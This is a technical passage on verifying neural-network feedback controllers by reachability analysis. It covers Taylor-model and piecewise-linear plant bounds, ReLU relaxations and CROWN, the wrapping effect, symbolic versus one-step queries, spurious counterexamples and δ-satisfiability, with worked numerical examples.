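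The discarded terms and the errors from non-polynomial functions go into the interval, which does not record which starting state caused which error. A higher order makes the interval smaller but requires more terms. A polynomial of order 4 in the six cruise-control states and time can have up to 330 terms, and the solution needs one such polynomial for each state variable. For the 12-state airplane, each polynomial can have up to 2,380 terms.

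JuliaReach, the tool that proved the unicycle property, also uses Taylor models, and its users can set the order in time and the order in the state separately. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, the products of those terms with time, so the size of its models grows with the square of the dimension. The models run efficiently on graphics processors, but the interval has to cover the remaining nonlinearity.

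### Piecewise-linear bounds and the pendulum

OVERT, which works on discrete-time plants, uses only straight lines, but more of them. It first breaks each formula into elementary steps. For sin(x² + y − log z), it introduces a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b and d = sin c. The equation for c is linear, so it stays exact. OVERT replaces the other three with upper and lower bounds, so a, for example, can take any value between the bounds on x². The result is an **abstract model**, a simplified system that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more.

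To bound a function of one variable, OVERT divides the variable's range at the points where the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards. Secants bound the curve from above and tangents from below where it bends upwards, and the reverse holds where it bends downwards. OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For secants, this means the slope of the curve at each breakpoint equals the slope of the line between the two neighbouring breakpoints. For x², the breakpoints are equally spaced.

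The pendulum obeys

θ̈ = (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²)

where ℓ is the length of the rod, m the mass at its end, g the gravitational acceleration and u the motor's torque. With ω for the angular velocity and Δ for the length of a step, the discrete-time version is

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + Δ ω(k)
ω(k+1) = ω(k) + Δ ( (g/ℓ) sin θ(k) + u(k)/(mℓ²) ).

Only sin θ is nonlinear. OVERT replaces it with a new variable v and requires L(θ) ≤ v ≤ U(θ). In an example with two line segments on each side of zero, the bounds between 0 and π/2 are as follows.

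- The upper bound U follows the tangent at 0, which is y = θ, up to θ = 1. From there it follows the tangent at π/2, which is y = 1.
- The lower bound L consists of two secants that meet on the curve at θ = 0.881. At this angle, the slope of the sine equals the slope of the line from (0, 0) to (π/2, 1).

For negative angles the bounds are reversed, with secants above the curve and tangents below. OVERT then raises U by 0.01 and lowers L by 0.01 so that rounding errors cannot push a bound across the curve.

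The gap is widest at θ = 1, where sin θ is 0.84 but v can be between 0.80 and 1.01. The benchmark pendulum has g/ℓ = 2 and a time step of 0.1 seconds, so a gap of this size could add about 0.04 radians per second to the range of ω in one step. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the relative error of every bound below 2 per cent.

Piecewise-linear bounds fit well with a ReLU network because both consist of maxima, minima and linear terms. For positive angles, for example, U is min(θ, 1) + 0.01. One mixed-integer linear program can therefore encode both the network and the plant, with extra binary variables to select the segments. More segments add more of these variables, but Sidrane and colleagues found that the solving time depended more on the network's binary variables.

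The OVERT paper also compares the tool with dReal, a solver that reasons about nonlinear functions directly. On the pendulum problem, with 25 steps and a network of 50 ReLUs, dReal reached the 12-hour time limit, while OVERT proved safety in 77 seconds. On TORA, a cart with a rotating weight inside, both tools proved the property over 15 steps, OVERT in 79 seconds and dReal in three and a half hours.

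### Polyhedral enclosures of products

Products of two variables are awkward for OVERT. In the unicycle benchmark, for example, the car's position changes at the rate s cos φ, where s is the speed and φ the heading. OVERT shifts both factors to make them positive and then uses the identity xy = exp(log x + log y), so each product adds three curves to bound.

Akinwande and colleagues bound the product as a surface instead. Their tool, OvertPoly, lays a grid over the ranges of φ and s and computes a lower and an upper value at every grid point. It then divides the grid cells into triangles (or simplices, their higher-dimensional equivalents) and interpolates linearly within each one. This produces two faceted surfaces with the true surface between them, and the space they enclose is the **polyhedral enclosure**.

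OvertPoly builds the values at the grid points from bounds on the separate factors. For a sum, it adds the bounds. For a product, it takes the extreme values of both factors over a grid cell, multiplies them in every combination, and keeps the smallest and largest results. A grid point that belongs to several cells gets the weakest of their bounds. The resulting enclosure is sound but can be loose. For example, if φ and s both range from −5 to 5 and the grid has a single cell, the enclosure of s cos φ is a cube that extends from −5 to 5 in every direction.

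The McCormick inequalities give tighter bounds on a product. Let x range from x₁ to x₂ and y from y₁ to y₂. Neither x − x₁ nor y − y₁ is negative, so their product is not negative either, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ x₁y + y₁x − x₁y₁.

The other three pairs of factors give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. If both variables range from 0 to 1, then xy is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1, and at most x and at most y. At the centre, where xy is ¼, these bounds allow any value from 0 to ½. Halving both ranges reduces the gap to a quarter of its size, as with x². Over five steps of the unicycle, the McCormick bounds reduced the volume of the computed set by 56 per cent and increased the running time from 20 to 24 seconds.

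The number of simplices grows quickly with the number of variables in a nonlinear function. A grid with ten cells along each axis has 200 triangles in two dimensions and at least 5,000 tetrahedra in three. The basic encoding uses one binary variable per simplex. A more compact encoding numbers the simplices in binary, so 5,000 of them need only 13 variables. This cut OvertPoly's running time by 32 per cent on TORA and by 16 per cent on the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues took these modest gains as a sign that the number of binary variables was not the main cause of long solving times. In many plants, though, each equation involves only a few of the variables. The cruise-control equations involve two or three each, so the grids stay small even though the state has six dimensions.

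OvertPoly is usually faster but somewhat less precise than OVERT's own verification program. On the unicycle, it was four times faster, but its final set was about 60 per cent larger.

### Interval and mixed-monotone bounds

The tool immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, encloses the states with much less computation. It keeps only a box around them and computes how its bounds change over time.

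The acceleration of the following car in the cruise scenario obeys ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v². Write a⁻ and a⁺ for the lower and upper bounds on a, and likewise for the command c and the speed v. As long as the speed is positive, the bounds can follow the equations

ȧ⁻ = −2a⁻ + 2c⁻ − 0.0001 (v⁺)²
ȧ⁺ = −2a⁺ + 2c⁺ − 0.0001 (v⁻)².

Drag is strongest at the highest speed, so the lower bound on acceleration uses the upper bound on speed. In the first equation, the term −2a becomes −2a⁻ because a trajectory could cross the lower bound only where a equals a⁻.

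These equations rely on the right-hand side rising with c and falling with v. A function f is **mixed-monotone** if there is a function d(x, y) that never falls as x rises, never rises as y rises, and equals f(x) when y = x. Setting x to the box's lower bounds and y to its upper bounds then gives a lower bound on f over the box, and swapping them gives an upper bound. When f is the rate of change of a state variable, the monotonicity conditions apply only to the other variables.

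A plant with n state variables thus becomes a system of 2n equations, called an embedding system. Sasaki and colleagues explain that a single trajectory of this system over-approximates the reachable set. For cruise control, the program solves 12 equations once, without polynomials or optimisation over the plant.

A box, however, cannot represent any relation between variables. For x between 0 and 1, the exact range of x² is also 0 to 1, but the box containing the pairs (x, x²) is the whole unit square, with an area of 1. The parallelogram between the secant and the parallel tangent also contains these pairs and has an area of ¼. Splitting the interval into N equal cells reduces the total area to 1/N for the boxes and 1/(4N²) for the parallelograms, so the boxes tighten much more slowly as N grows.

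The immrax toolbox reduces this loss by combining the box method with linear bounds that CROWN computes on the network's output. It also has a second algorithm for reducing the loss, which replaces the box with a polytope and linearises the system around a central trajectory.

### Joining the network analysis to the plant analysis

At each control step, a verifier must pass a set of states to the network analysis and a set of control values back to the plant analysis. The two analyses often use different kinds of set. For example, NNV, the tool that Tran and colleagues used for cruise control, uses star sets for the controller and CORA's zonotopes for a nonlinear plant.

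When NNV and CORA are combined, each control step begins with a star set of states. NNV propagates this set through the network and obtains one or more stars of control values. Most stars are not zonotopes, so the control values generally have to be enclosed in a larger zonotope. CORA takes this zonotope and the set of states, holds the command constant, and encloses the plant's motion until the next reading. The final zonotope of states is already a star set with simple constraints on its weights, so converting it back adds no over-approximation.

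Converting the stars to a zonotope adds points that were not in the stars. It can also break the link between each state and its own control value, which enlarges the computed set even when the plant is linear. Schilling and colleagues criticise NNV for losing dependencies in this way. An exact analysis of the network does not prevent this loss, because it happens in the later conversion.

The method implemented in JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. To turn a Taylor model into a zonotope, it keeps the constant and linear terms exactly and encloses the remaining terms in a box. In one example, the first coordinate is 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, so it becomes 0.3 ± 0.3, and the coordinate becomes −0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 2 ± 0.3. Only the network analysis uses this simplified set. For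 the next plant computation, JuliaReach returns to the original Taylor model of the state and replaces only the control inputs, which preserves the curved shape of the state set.

CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output with linear functions of the state and combines these symbolically with Taylor models from Flow*. This preserves the control value's dependence on the state, up to the error of the linear bounds. OVERT and OvertPoly need no conversion within a step because they encode the network and the plant over the same state variables in one mixed-integer program.

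## How over-approximation grows from step to step

The verifier in *POLAR-Express* (2023), like many others for nonlinear plants, starts each control step from the set it computed in the previous one. Enclosing the plant's behavior adds some over-approximation at every step, and including the controller adds more. The verifier may pair states with control values that never occur together, replace the ReLUs with looser bounds, or have to fit the result into a simple shape. Each later step then starts from a set that is already too large.

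### Treating the control as an independent range

In the earlier example, the plant is x(1) = x(0) + u, the controller is u = −½ max(0, x(0)), and the starting states lie between −1 and 1. A program that treats u as independent of x(0) gets the interval [−1.5, 1] after one step instead of the exact [−1, 0.5]. The lower bound −1.5 combines the starting state −1 with the control −½, which the controller applies only at the starting state 1.

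At the next step, the program again allows the strongest push at every state and gets [−2, 1]. After k steps, the computed set is [−1 − k/2, 1], so after ten steps it runs from −6 to 1, while the true set runs from −1 to 0.001.

The growth can also be exponential. The controller u = −½x, which a network can represent with two ReLUs, halves the width of the true set at every step. If the state lies in [−r, r], the control lies in [−r/2, r/2], and adding the two ranges gives [−1.5r, 1.5r]. After ten steps, the computed set is 58 times as wide as the initial set, although the true set has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its initial width. Adding the ranges discards the dependence of the control on the state, so the stabilising corrections widen the computed set just as a disturbance that can push any state outwards would.

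*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls such bounds excessively conservative, because a controller would apply both of its extreme values at every state only in pathological cases. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) avoids the addition for linear plants by turning the whole loop into a single ReLU network. The identity x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is used to pass the state unchanged through the network's layers, alongside the controller's neurons. The last layer then combines each state with its own control value.

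### The triangle around a ReLU

A ReLU whose input z ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above 0, can be on or off. Exact methods split the set at this point. A program can avoid the split by replacing the ReLU's bent graph with the triangle whose corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The output y then only has to satisfy

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to −lu/(u − l). Its area is −lu/2, so the relaxation is loosest when the input range extends far on both sides of zero. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a score based on this area to choose which neurons to relax, so that the number of two-valued weights in its hybrid zonotopes stays within a fixed limit.

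In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so y ≤ (x(0) + 1)/2, and the next state is x(1) = x(0) − ½y. If the program keeps y tied to x(0) through the triangle, it gets these bounds:

- Since y ≥ x(0) and y ≥ 0, the next state is at most x(0)/2 for positive starts and at most x(0) for negative ones, so it never exceeds 0.5.
- Since y ≤ (x(0) + 1)/2, the next state is at least ¾x(0) − ¼, which is never below −1.

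The result is [−1, 0.5], the exact set, so the extra width of [−1.5, 1] came entirely from the lost dependence, not from relaxing the ReLU. The relaxation also adds no width for any other single neuron with one state variable, because a linear function on a triangle reaches its extremes at the corners, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph.

With two neurons, the relaxation does add surplus. Let p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x). The controller u = −p + q equals −x, so the plant x + u moves every state to 0 in one step. At x = 0, the triangles allow p and q to take any value from 0 to ½ independently, and the computed set is [−½, ½]. Independent intervals give [−2, 2]. After another step, the triangles give [−¼, ¼] and the intervals [−4, 4]. The triangles shrink with the set, so in this loop their error halves at every step, while the error from lost dependence doubles.

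### Linear bound propagation

Solving linear programs with a triangle for every neuron is slow for large networks. **Linear bound propagation** replaces the optimisation with direct formulas. Its best-known form is CROWN, and Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use its successor α,β-CROWN in control. The method keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line,

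y ≥ αz

where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The program works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. For an upper bound, it replaces each positively weighted ReLU with its upper line and each negatively weighted ReLU with its lower line. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. The result is a linear function of the last layer's inputs. These inputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's ReLUs, so the program substitutes these sums and repeats the procedure until only the network's input remains. It also needs a range [l, u] for every neuron, which it can find by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output.

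For the controller u = −p + q on [−1, 1], choosing α = ½ for both neurons gives

−x − ½ ≤ u ≤ −x + ½.

Adding x gives [−½, ½], the same as with the full triangles. Choosing α = 0 gives the looser interval [−1, 1]. Because the result depends on the slopes, α,β-CROWN searches for good ones. Plain interval arithmetic gives −1 ≤ u ≤ 1. These bounds do not depend on x, so nothing cancels when the program adds the state x.

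According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and graphics processors can run many passes at once. Everett and colleagues used CROWN's bounds to compute reachable sets for linear plants. To find how far the next set extends in a given direction, their program takes the upper or lower linear bound on each control input, whichever pushes the state further that way. It then maximises the resulting linear function over the current set. The resulting bounds were looser than those of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, but much faster to compute. Everett and colleagues used some of the saved time to split the initial set, which left them with a fifth of the earlier method's over-approximation error in 1/150 of its time.

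### The wrapping effect

Even with perfect bounds on the network and the plant, errors can grow because of the shape that the program uses to store the set. The **wrapping effect** is the growth of error caused by repeatedly enclosing a set in a simple shape. It occurs even in a linear system with no network at all, such as

x₁(k+1) = (x₁(k) − x₂(k))/√2,  x₂(k+1) = (x₁(k) + x₂(k))/√2.

Suppose a system rotates every state by 45° about the origin at each step, and the initial set is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. After one step the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the program stores only this box, the next step rotates the box, and the new box around it is √2 times wider again. After 20 steps, the box is 1,024 times as wide as the initial square and has more than a million times its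 area. The true square has made two and a half turns and covers exactly the same points as at the start.

Each box is the tightest one around the set it encloses. The error comes from the box's corners, which contain no reachable states but serve as starting points for the next step.

Oscillating systems turn their sets in this way. In the TORA benchmark, a spring connects the cart to a wall, and apart from a small coupling term, the first two state variables obey

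x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + 0.1x₂(k),  x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) − 0.1x₁(k).

Keeping only a box around the reachable set makes the state variables' ranges 10 per cent wider at every step, which compounds to about four times as wide over the benchmark's 15 steps.

A zonotope can represent the turned square exactly, but the plant enclosure and the ReLU relaxation add new generators at every step, so the program eventually has to merge some of them, usually by enclosing them in a box. Polynomial zonotopes have the same problem. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that at high polynomial degrees, the boxes in their representation, not the plant's behaviour, limited what they could prove. Entesari and Fazlyab reduce the mismatch by using polytopes and choosing new face directions at every step, based on the weights of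 the network and the plant.

### How the errors reinforce each other

A larger set gives each neuron a wider input range, which makes the triangles larger and leaves more neurons undecided. It also makes the plant enclosure looser, since the linearisation error grows roughly with the square of the set's width. A simple model of the computed width w is

w(k+1) = 0.9 w(k) + 0.1 w(k)²

where the first term stands for a loop that pulls its states together and the second for the linearisation error. A set that starts with width 0.8 shrinks to 0.6 after ten steps. A set that starts with width 1.2 grows to 1.7 after ten steps, 13 after 20 and more than 1,000 after 23. A computed set can therefore look harmless for many steps and then diverge within a few.

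Sidrane and colleagues saw an extreme case when they ran NNV on the pendulum benchmark. During the first 20 steps, its sets were up to 1,000 to 10,000 times as wide as OVERT's. The sets then grew to widths of around a million, and in the last steps they collapsed to lines that no longer contained the true states, probably because of numerical errors. NNV was built for continuous-time plants at the time, and Sidrane and colleagues had added the discrete-time support themselves, so the failure may not reflect how the tool performs in its intended use.

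A wide set can also make a Taylor polynomial useless. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1, where the Taylor series at 0 converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. Over the whole interval, an enclosure based on the degree-10 polynomial is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and higher degrees make the enclosure even wider. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval rather than near a single point. Their enclosure of the same degree is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. In closed loops, using Chebyshev polynomials sometimes turned an "unknown" result into a proof. The gain depends on the functions in the loop, and for a polynomial plant both methods give identical results.

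### Concrete, symbolic and hybrid-symbolic sets

The main way to limit wrapping is to keep later states linked to earlier ones, so the program does not have to restart from a box at each step. Sidrane and colleagues compare several ways to do this in OVERT.

In the **concrete** procedure, OVERT computes a box around the states after one step and uses that box as the initial set of a new one-step problem. Each problem is small, but the boxes cause wrapping, which produces the 1,024-fold growth in the rotation example.

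In the **symbolic** procedure, OVERT puts several copies of the loop into one mixed-integer linear program, one copy per step. The intermediate states stay in the program as unknowns, tied to the initial state by the constraints of every step. To get a box after n steps, OVERT solves

minimise and maximise xⱼ(n)
subject to x(0) ∈ X₀ and the constraints of steps 1 to n

for each state variable xⱼ. For the turning square, a symbolic query over 20 steps returns exactly the initial square.

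Some over-approximation remains because OVERT needs a range for every intermediate variable before it can bound the plant's nonlinear functions. It takes these ranges from concrete one-step sets. If the ranges are too wide, the bounds on functions such as the sine become looser than necessary. The symbolic constraints still exclude most of the unreachable states in those sets.

The **hybrid-symbolic** procedure makes long problems manageable by computing a box only at selected steps. On the pendulum, OVERT computed symbolic sets at steps 10, 20 and 25, each starting from the previous symbolic set, and used one-step sets in between. The in-between sets matter because a violation could occur at any step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that a method that always jumps m steps gives sets only at multiples of m.

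The pendulum's angle had to stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. For both controllers, the one-step sets were too loose to prove this, but the hybrid sets proved it. For the smaller controller, with two layers of 25 neurons, the hybrid proof took 99 seconds, while NNV ran for 483 seconds without proving the bound. For the larger controller, with two layers of 50 neurons, computing the one-step sets took less than 4 minutes and the hybrid sets just under 12 minutes.

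On TORA, the hybrid procedure took less than 4 minutes for a controller with three layers of 25 neurons. NNV was tracking almost two million polytopes by step 8 and reached the 12-hour limit. For a controller with three layers of 100 neurons, OVERT took more than 18 hours. It had to compute a box every five steps to keep the queries manageable, and the gain in tightness over one-step sets was smaller than on the pendulum.

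Cruise control also showed only a modest gain over 55 steps, with symbolic sets at steps 20, 40 and 55. Sidrane and colleagues attribute this to properties of the closed loop. One likely factor is that higher acceleration raises the speed, which moves the car further along the road. Ignoring drag and the controller's reaction, the highest corner of one box therefore moves to the highest corner of the next, and boxing does not widen the range of any variable. This does not hold for the turning square, because raising x₂ lowers the next value of x₁.

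If only the safety verdict matters, OVERT can skip the final box. It adds the unsafe set to the constraints and checks whether any solution exists. This **feasibility query** avoids the over-approximation that the box adds and does not have to find the exact minimum and maximum of every variable. For the largest TORA controller, it reduced the time from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. However, each new specification needs its own feasibility query, whereas a computed set can be reused for further questions about the same loop.

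### Choosing the length of a symbolic query

Sidrane and colleagues chose the symbolic steps by hand, whereas *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automates the choice within a time budget. The program first runs symbolic queries from the initial set over one step, then two, then three. When it estimates that a longer query would exceed the budget, it covers the rest of the horizon in jumps about as long as the longest query it completed. Starting with long queries keeps the early sets tight, which matters because early errors have the most time to grow.

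The method was tested on a car with four state variables over ten steps. Since the true reachable set is unknown, each computed volume was divided by the volume of a box around a million simulated runs. Such a box can miss extreme states, so the ratios may overstate the error.

| Controller and measure | One-step sets | Hand-chosen mix | Automatic mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, volume ratio | 37.7 | 4.90 | 3.89 |
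| 100 neurons, time | 10.3 s | 400 s | 117 s |
| 200 neurons, volume ratio | 37.9 | 5.29 | 4.43 |
| 200 neurons, time | 11.1 s | 378 s | 131 s |

Volume multiplies the errors in all four dimensions. The ratio of the boxes' summed half-widths for the smaller controller fell from 1.88 with one-step sets to 1.28 with the automatic mix. A larger budget usually gave tighter sets, but not always, because the method is a heuristic.

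*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes the same trade-off but calls a single query over the whole horizon "one-shot verification" and a series of shorter queries "recursive reachability analysis".

### Carrying linear bounds and Taylor models forward

A Taylor model, like a mixed-integer program, can keep the link between steps, because its polynomial expresses the current state in terms of earlier variables. Tools can lose this link when they pass the set to the network analysis. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, say that earlier combinations of Taylor models with CROWN typically convert the Taylor model to intervals first, because CROWN takes a box as input. CROWN's bounds may still be linear in the state, but they must hold over the whole box, which includes unreachable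 combinations of state values.

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, writes the state as c + Az + r, where the variables z come from earlier steps and r is an error confined to an interval. It treats this formula as an extra first layer of the network, so that the inputs, z and r, form a box. It then runs CROWN, requiring the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, as the bounds −x ± ½ in the earlier example do. Two parallel bounds are equivalent to one linear function plus an interval, which is again a linear Taylor model in z. The states and controls therefore share the same variables, and their errors can cancel in the next plant computation.

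For discrete-time models, Shen and Chou compared this stepwise method with running CROWN across all ten steps at once. The joint run gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. For a group of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, its sets were on average 1.37 times as large as those from 100,000 simulated runs.

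The interval r still causes wrapping, because it does not record where its errors came from. *Shrink wrapping* counters this by replacing the Taylor model with a slightly larger set that depends linearly on fresh variables and has no separate error interval. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) explains that this may increase the error at first but reduces it considerably in the long run, because the program can again carry the whole set forward symbolically. The simplest version, which puts a box around the set, works badly in high dimensions, so the paper applies shrink wrapping separately to the physical state and to the variables of the control algorithm.

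### Frequent control steps and long horizons

When a controller acts more often, the program must enclose the set more often over the same period. If the square makes one full turn in eight steps of 45°, boxing it at every step makes it 16 times as wide. With 80 steps of 4.5°, it becomes about 335 times as wide. Each step adds less error, but there are ten times as many steps. As the steps become even shorter, the total growth approaches a factor of e^(2π) ≈ 535, where 2π is the angle of a full turn in radians.

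Symbolic queries reduce the number of boxes but need a copy of the controller for every step. A ten-step query with the smaller pendulum controller contains 500 ReLUs, and doubling the control frequency doubles this number over the same period. Sidrane and Tumova note that if each step adds m binary variables, the worst-case solving time for n steps grows like 2ⁿᵐ. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe the same conflict across the field, where methods that encode the loop as a combinatorial problem are more precise than methods that propagate sets through it, but take much longer and handle fewer dimensions.

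The growth compounds over a longer horizon. Two turns make the box 256 times as wide in steps of 45°, and more than 100,000 times as wide in steps of 4.5°. Shen and Chou tested their continuous-time method on a quadrotor over horizons up to five times as long as in their main experiments. In 42 per cent of the runs, the computed set became infinitely large. In the rest, its median volume at the longest horizon was 18.6 times that of the simulated states. Splitting the initial ranges of the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced this ratio to 6.2, but 24 per cent of the runs still diverged.

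## What makes a counterexample spurious

An abstract model allows more behaviour than the original system, so a solver can find violations in the model that the original system cannot produce. Sidrane and colleagues describe a spurious counterexample as a point in state space, reported by the solver, where the property fails for the abstract system but holds for the original one. The term is older than neural-network verification. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) used it in model checking, the automatic checking of programs and similar systems, for errors that appear in a simplified model of a program but not in the program itself.

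The OVERT paper's definition has two readings. If "holds for the true system" refers to the system as a whole, only a safe system can have spurious counterexamples. If the phrase refers only to the violation that the solver reported, an unsafe system can have them too. The second reading is more useful because an engineer can decide whether one counterexample is spurious without first determining whether the whole system is safe.

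### What a tool can report

Some tools report only that the computed set overlaps the unsafe set. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes this check as a common way to verify neural-network controllers. The overlap is a false alarm if no state in the true reachable set R(k) is unsafe, which test runs alone cannot establish. The paper's method, ReachECO, uses failed verification to find where a controller needs correcting, builds in the corrections and verifies the result again. An overlap caused only by excess could therefore lead it to correct a controller that was already safe.

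A tool may also report a single unsafe state, such as a point picked from the overlap, without an initial state that leads to it. This state is spurious if no initial state leads to it at that step. Showing this requires a search backwards through the loop or some other argument about the whole initial set. Even if the state is unreachable, other states in the overlap may be reachable.

The most informative report is an **abstract trace**, a sequence of states that the abstract model allows, starting from an initial state and ending in the unsafe set. OVERT's feasibility queries produce such traces. The solver returns "SAT" (satisfiable) if it finds a possible violation and "UNSAT" if there is none, which proves safety.

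Without disturbances, each initial state has exactly one real trajectory. The abstract trace is spurious if the real trajectory from its initial state stays out of the unsafe set. Running the original system once from that state is enough to check this. If the real trajectory enters the unsafe set, the initial state is a real counterexample, even if later states in the abstract trace are slightly wrong.

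Disturbances complicate this test. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues allow an unknown disturbance from a given set at every step, so one initial state can have many real trajectories. A complete report of a violation must therefore include the disturbances as well as the initial state. Running the system from that state with those disturbances shows whether the reported violation is real. If it isn't, other disturbances might still produce a violation from the same state.

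### A quadratic plant

One control step of a system with a single state variable is enough to show all of these cases. Let

x(1) = x(0)² + u,  u = −½ max(0, x(0)),  0 ≤ x(0) ≤ 1

and suppose that the system is unsafe if x(1) ≤ −0.1. The initial state is never negative, so the ReLU passes it through unchanged and

x(1) = x(0)² − ½x(0).

This expression is lowest at x(0) = 0.25, where it equals −0.0625, and highest at x(0) = 1, where it equals 0.5. The true range is [−0.0625, 0.5], so the system is safe with a margin of 0.0375.

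Now let a verifier replace x(0)² with a new variable s and bound s by the secant and the midpoint tangent, so that x(0) − ¼ ≤ s ≤ x(0). The abstract model then allows any next state with

½x(0) − ¼ ≤ x(1) ≤ ½x(0).

The computed range is [−0.25, 0.5], which overlaps the unsafe set between −0.25 and −0.1. This overlap is a false alarm because every state in it is unreachable. For example, x(1) = −0.2 would require x(0)² − ½x(0) = −0.2, which has no real solution.

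If the solver minimises x(1), it returns the trace x(0) = 0, s = −0.25, x(1) = −0.25. In the real system, the square of 0 is 0 and the controller outputs 0, so the next state is 0. The trace is spurious, and the error comes entirely from s. OVERT encodes the ReLUs exactly, so the controller's output is always correct in its traces. A tool that relaxes the ReLUs can also produce a wrong control value.

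The most extreme violation in the abstract model is the minimum at x(0) = 0, where the tangent is ¼ below the curve, the largest gap on the interval. The model also contains a violation for every other initial state up to 0.3, so excluding only x(0) = 0 would let the solver return 0.001 next.

### The same trace in an unsafe system

Suppose instead that the system is unsafe when x(1) ≤ −0.05. The solver can return the same trace, which is still spurious because the real successor of 0 is still 0. But the system is no longer safe, because the initial state 0.25 leads to −0.0625. Refuting the trace from x(0) = 0 therefore doesn't show that the system is safe.

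The initial states that actually violate the new requirement lie between about 0.138 and 0.362, but in the abstract model any initial state from 0 to 0.4 can violate it. A reported initial state could therefore be real or spurious, depending on which one the solver returns.

At x(0) = 0.25, the abstract model allows next states as low as −0.125, but the true next state is −0.0625. A trace that ends at −0.125 therefore has the wrong final state. Both values are unsafe, though, so the initial state is still a real counterexample.

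The overlap between the computed range and the unsafe set now runs from −0.25 to −0.05. It correctly indicates that the system is unsafe, but only the part from −0.0625 to −0.05, a sixteenth of its width, is reachable. The state −0.06 is reachable from the initial states 0.2 and 0.3, while −0.2 is still unreachable. A tool that picked a state from this overlap at random would usually pick an unreachable one.

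### A real step from an unreachable state

A trace can also be spurious when every step in it is correct, if it starts from a state the system cannot reach. We can extend the example to a second control step, where only states with x(2) ≥ 0.05 are unsafe. A verifier that works one step at a time stores the range [−0.25, 0.5] for x(1) and starts a new query from it. For negative states the controller outputs 0, so x(2) = x(1)², and x(1) = −0.25 leads to the unsafe state x(2) = 0.0625.

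A simulation that starts at −0.25 would confirm this violation, because the plant takes −0.25 to 0.0625. However, no permitted initial state leads to −0.25. The lowest value x(1) can take is −0.0625. Its square is 0.0039, which x(2) never exceeds, so the system is safe.

The trace therefore has to begin in the initial set, not in an intermediate set that the verifier computed. Sidrane and colleagues point out that restarting from a box after every step allows more spurious counterexamples than their feasibility queries do.

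### Why proofs carry over and violations do not

Every run of the original system is also a run of the abstract model, so any property that holds for all abstract runs, such as safety, also holds for all real runs.

An unsafe run in the abstract model does not prove that the original system is unsafe, because the abstraction may have added that run. If the original system has an unsafe run, though, the abstract model has one too.

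*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* calls such abstractions "false negative techniques", where "negative" means answering "no" when asked whether the property holds. Someone who thinks of the verifier as an alarm could equally call a mistaken "no" a false positive.

This logic applies to any statement about all runs, including a requirement to reach a goal. If every abstract run reaches the goal, every real run does too. An abstract run that misses the goal may be spurious.

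The same logic can also prove that a system fails. Sidrane and colleagues tested a car that started about 10 metres from the origin and had to reach a small area around it within ten steps. The position sets that OVERT computed never touched this goal area, so no run could reach it. Because this result covered all runs, it also held for the real car, and every initial state was a real counterexample.

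All of this depends on the abstract model containing every real behaviour. Some researchers instead fit a model to data from the plant, and such a model may add false behaviour and omit real behaviour. Sidrane and colleagues note that proving such a model free of counterexamples does not prove that the original system is free of them. In the quadratic example, the line x(0) − ⅛ runs through the middle of the band around x(0)². Replacing the square with this line gives next states from −0.125 to 0.375. With the threshold at −0.1, the approximate model has a false violation at x(0) = 0. If states of 0.4 and above were unsafe instead, the model would appear safe, although the real system goes from 1 to 0.5.

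### δ-satisfiability

Some solvers include the uncertainty in their answers. No algorithm can decide every formula over the real numbers that contains the sine function, so *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) proposes a slightly easier question that numerical methods can answer reliably.

The user chooses a small positive number δ. The solver first writes the formula as a combination of equations of the form f(x) = 0, then relaxes each equation to |f(x)| ≤ δ. This relaxed formula is the **δ-weakening**. The solver must return one of two answers:

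- "unsat", which means that the original formula has no solution
- "δ-sat", which means that the δ-weakening has a solution

Sometimes both statements are true, because the original formula has no solution but the weakened one does. The solver may then return either answer.

For the quadratic system with the threshold at −0.1, the equations are

x(1) − x(0)² + ½x(0) = 0
−0.1 − x(1) − v = 0

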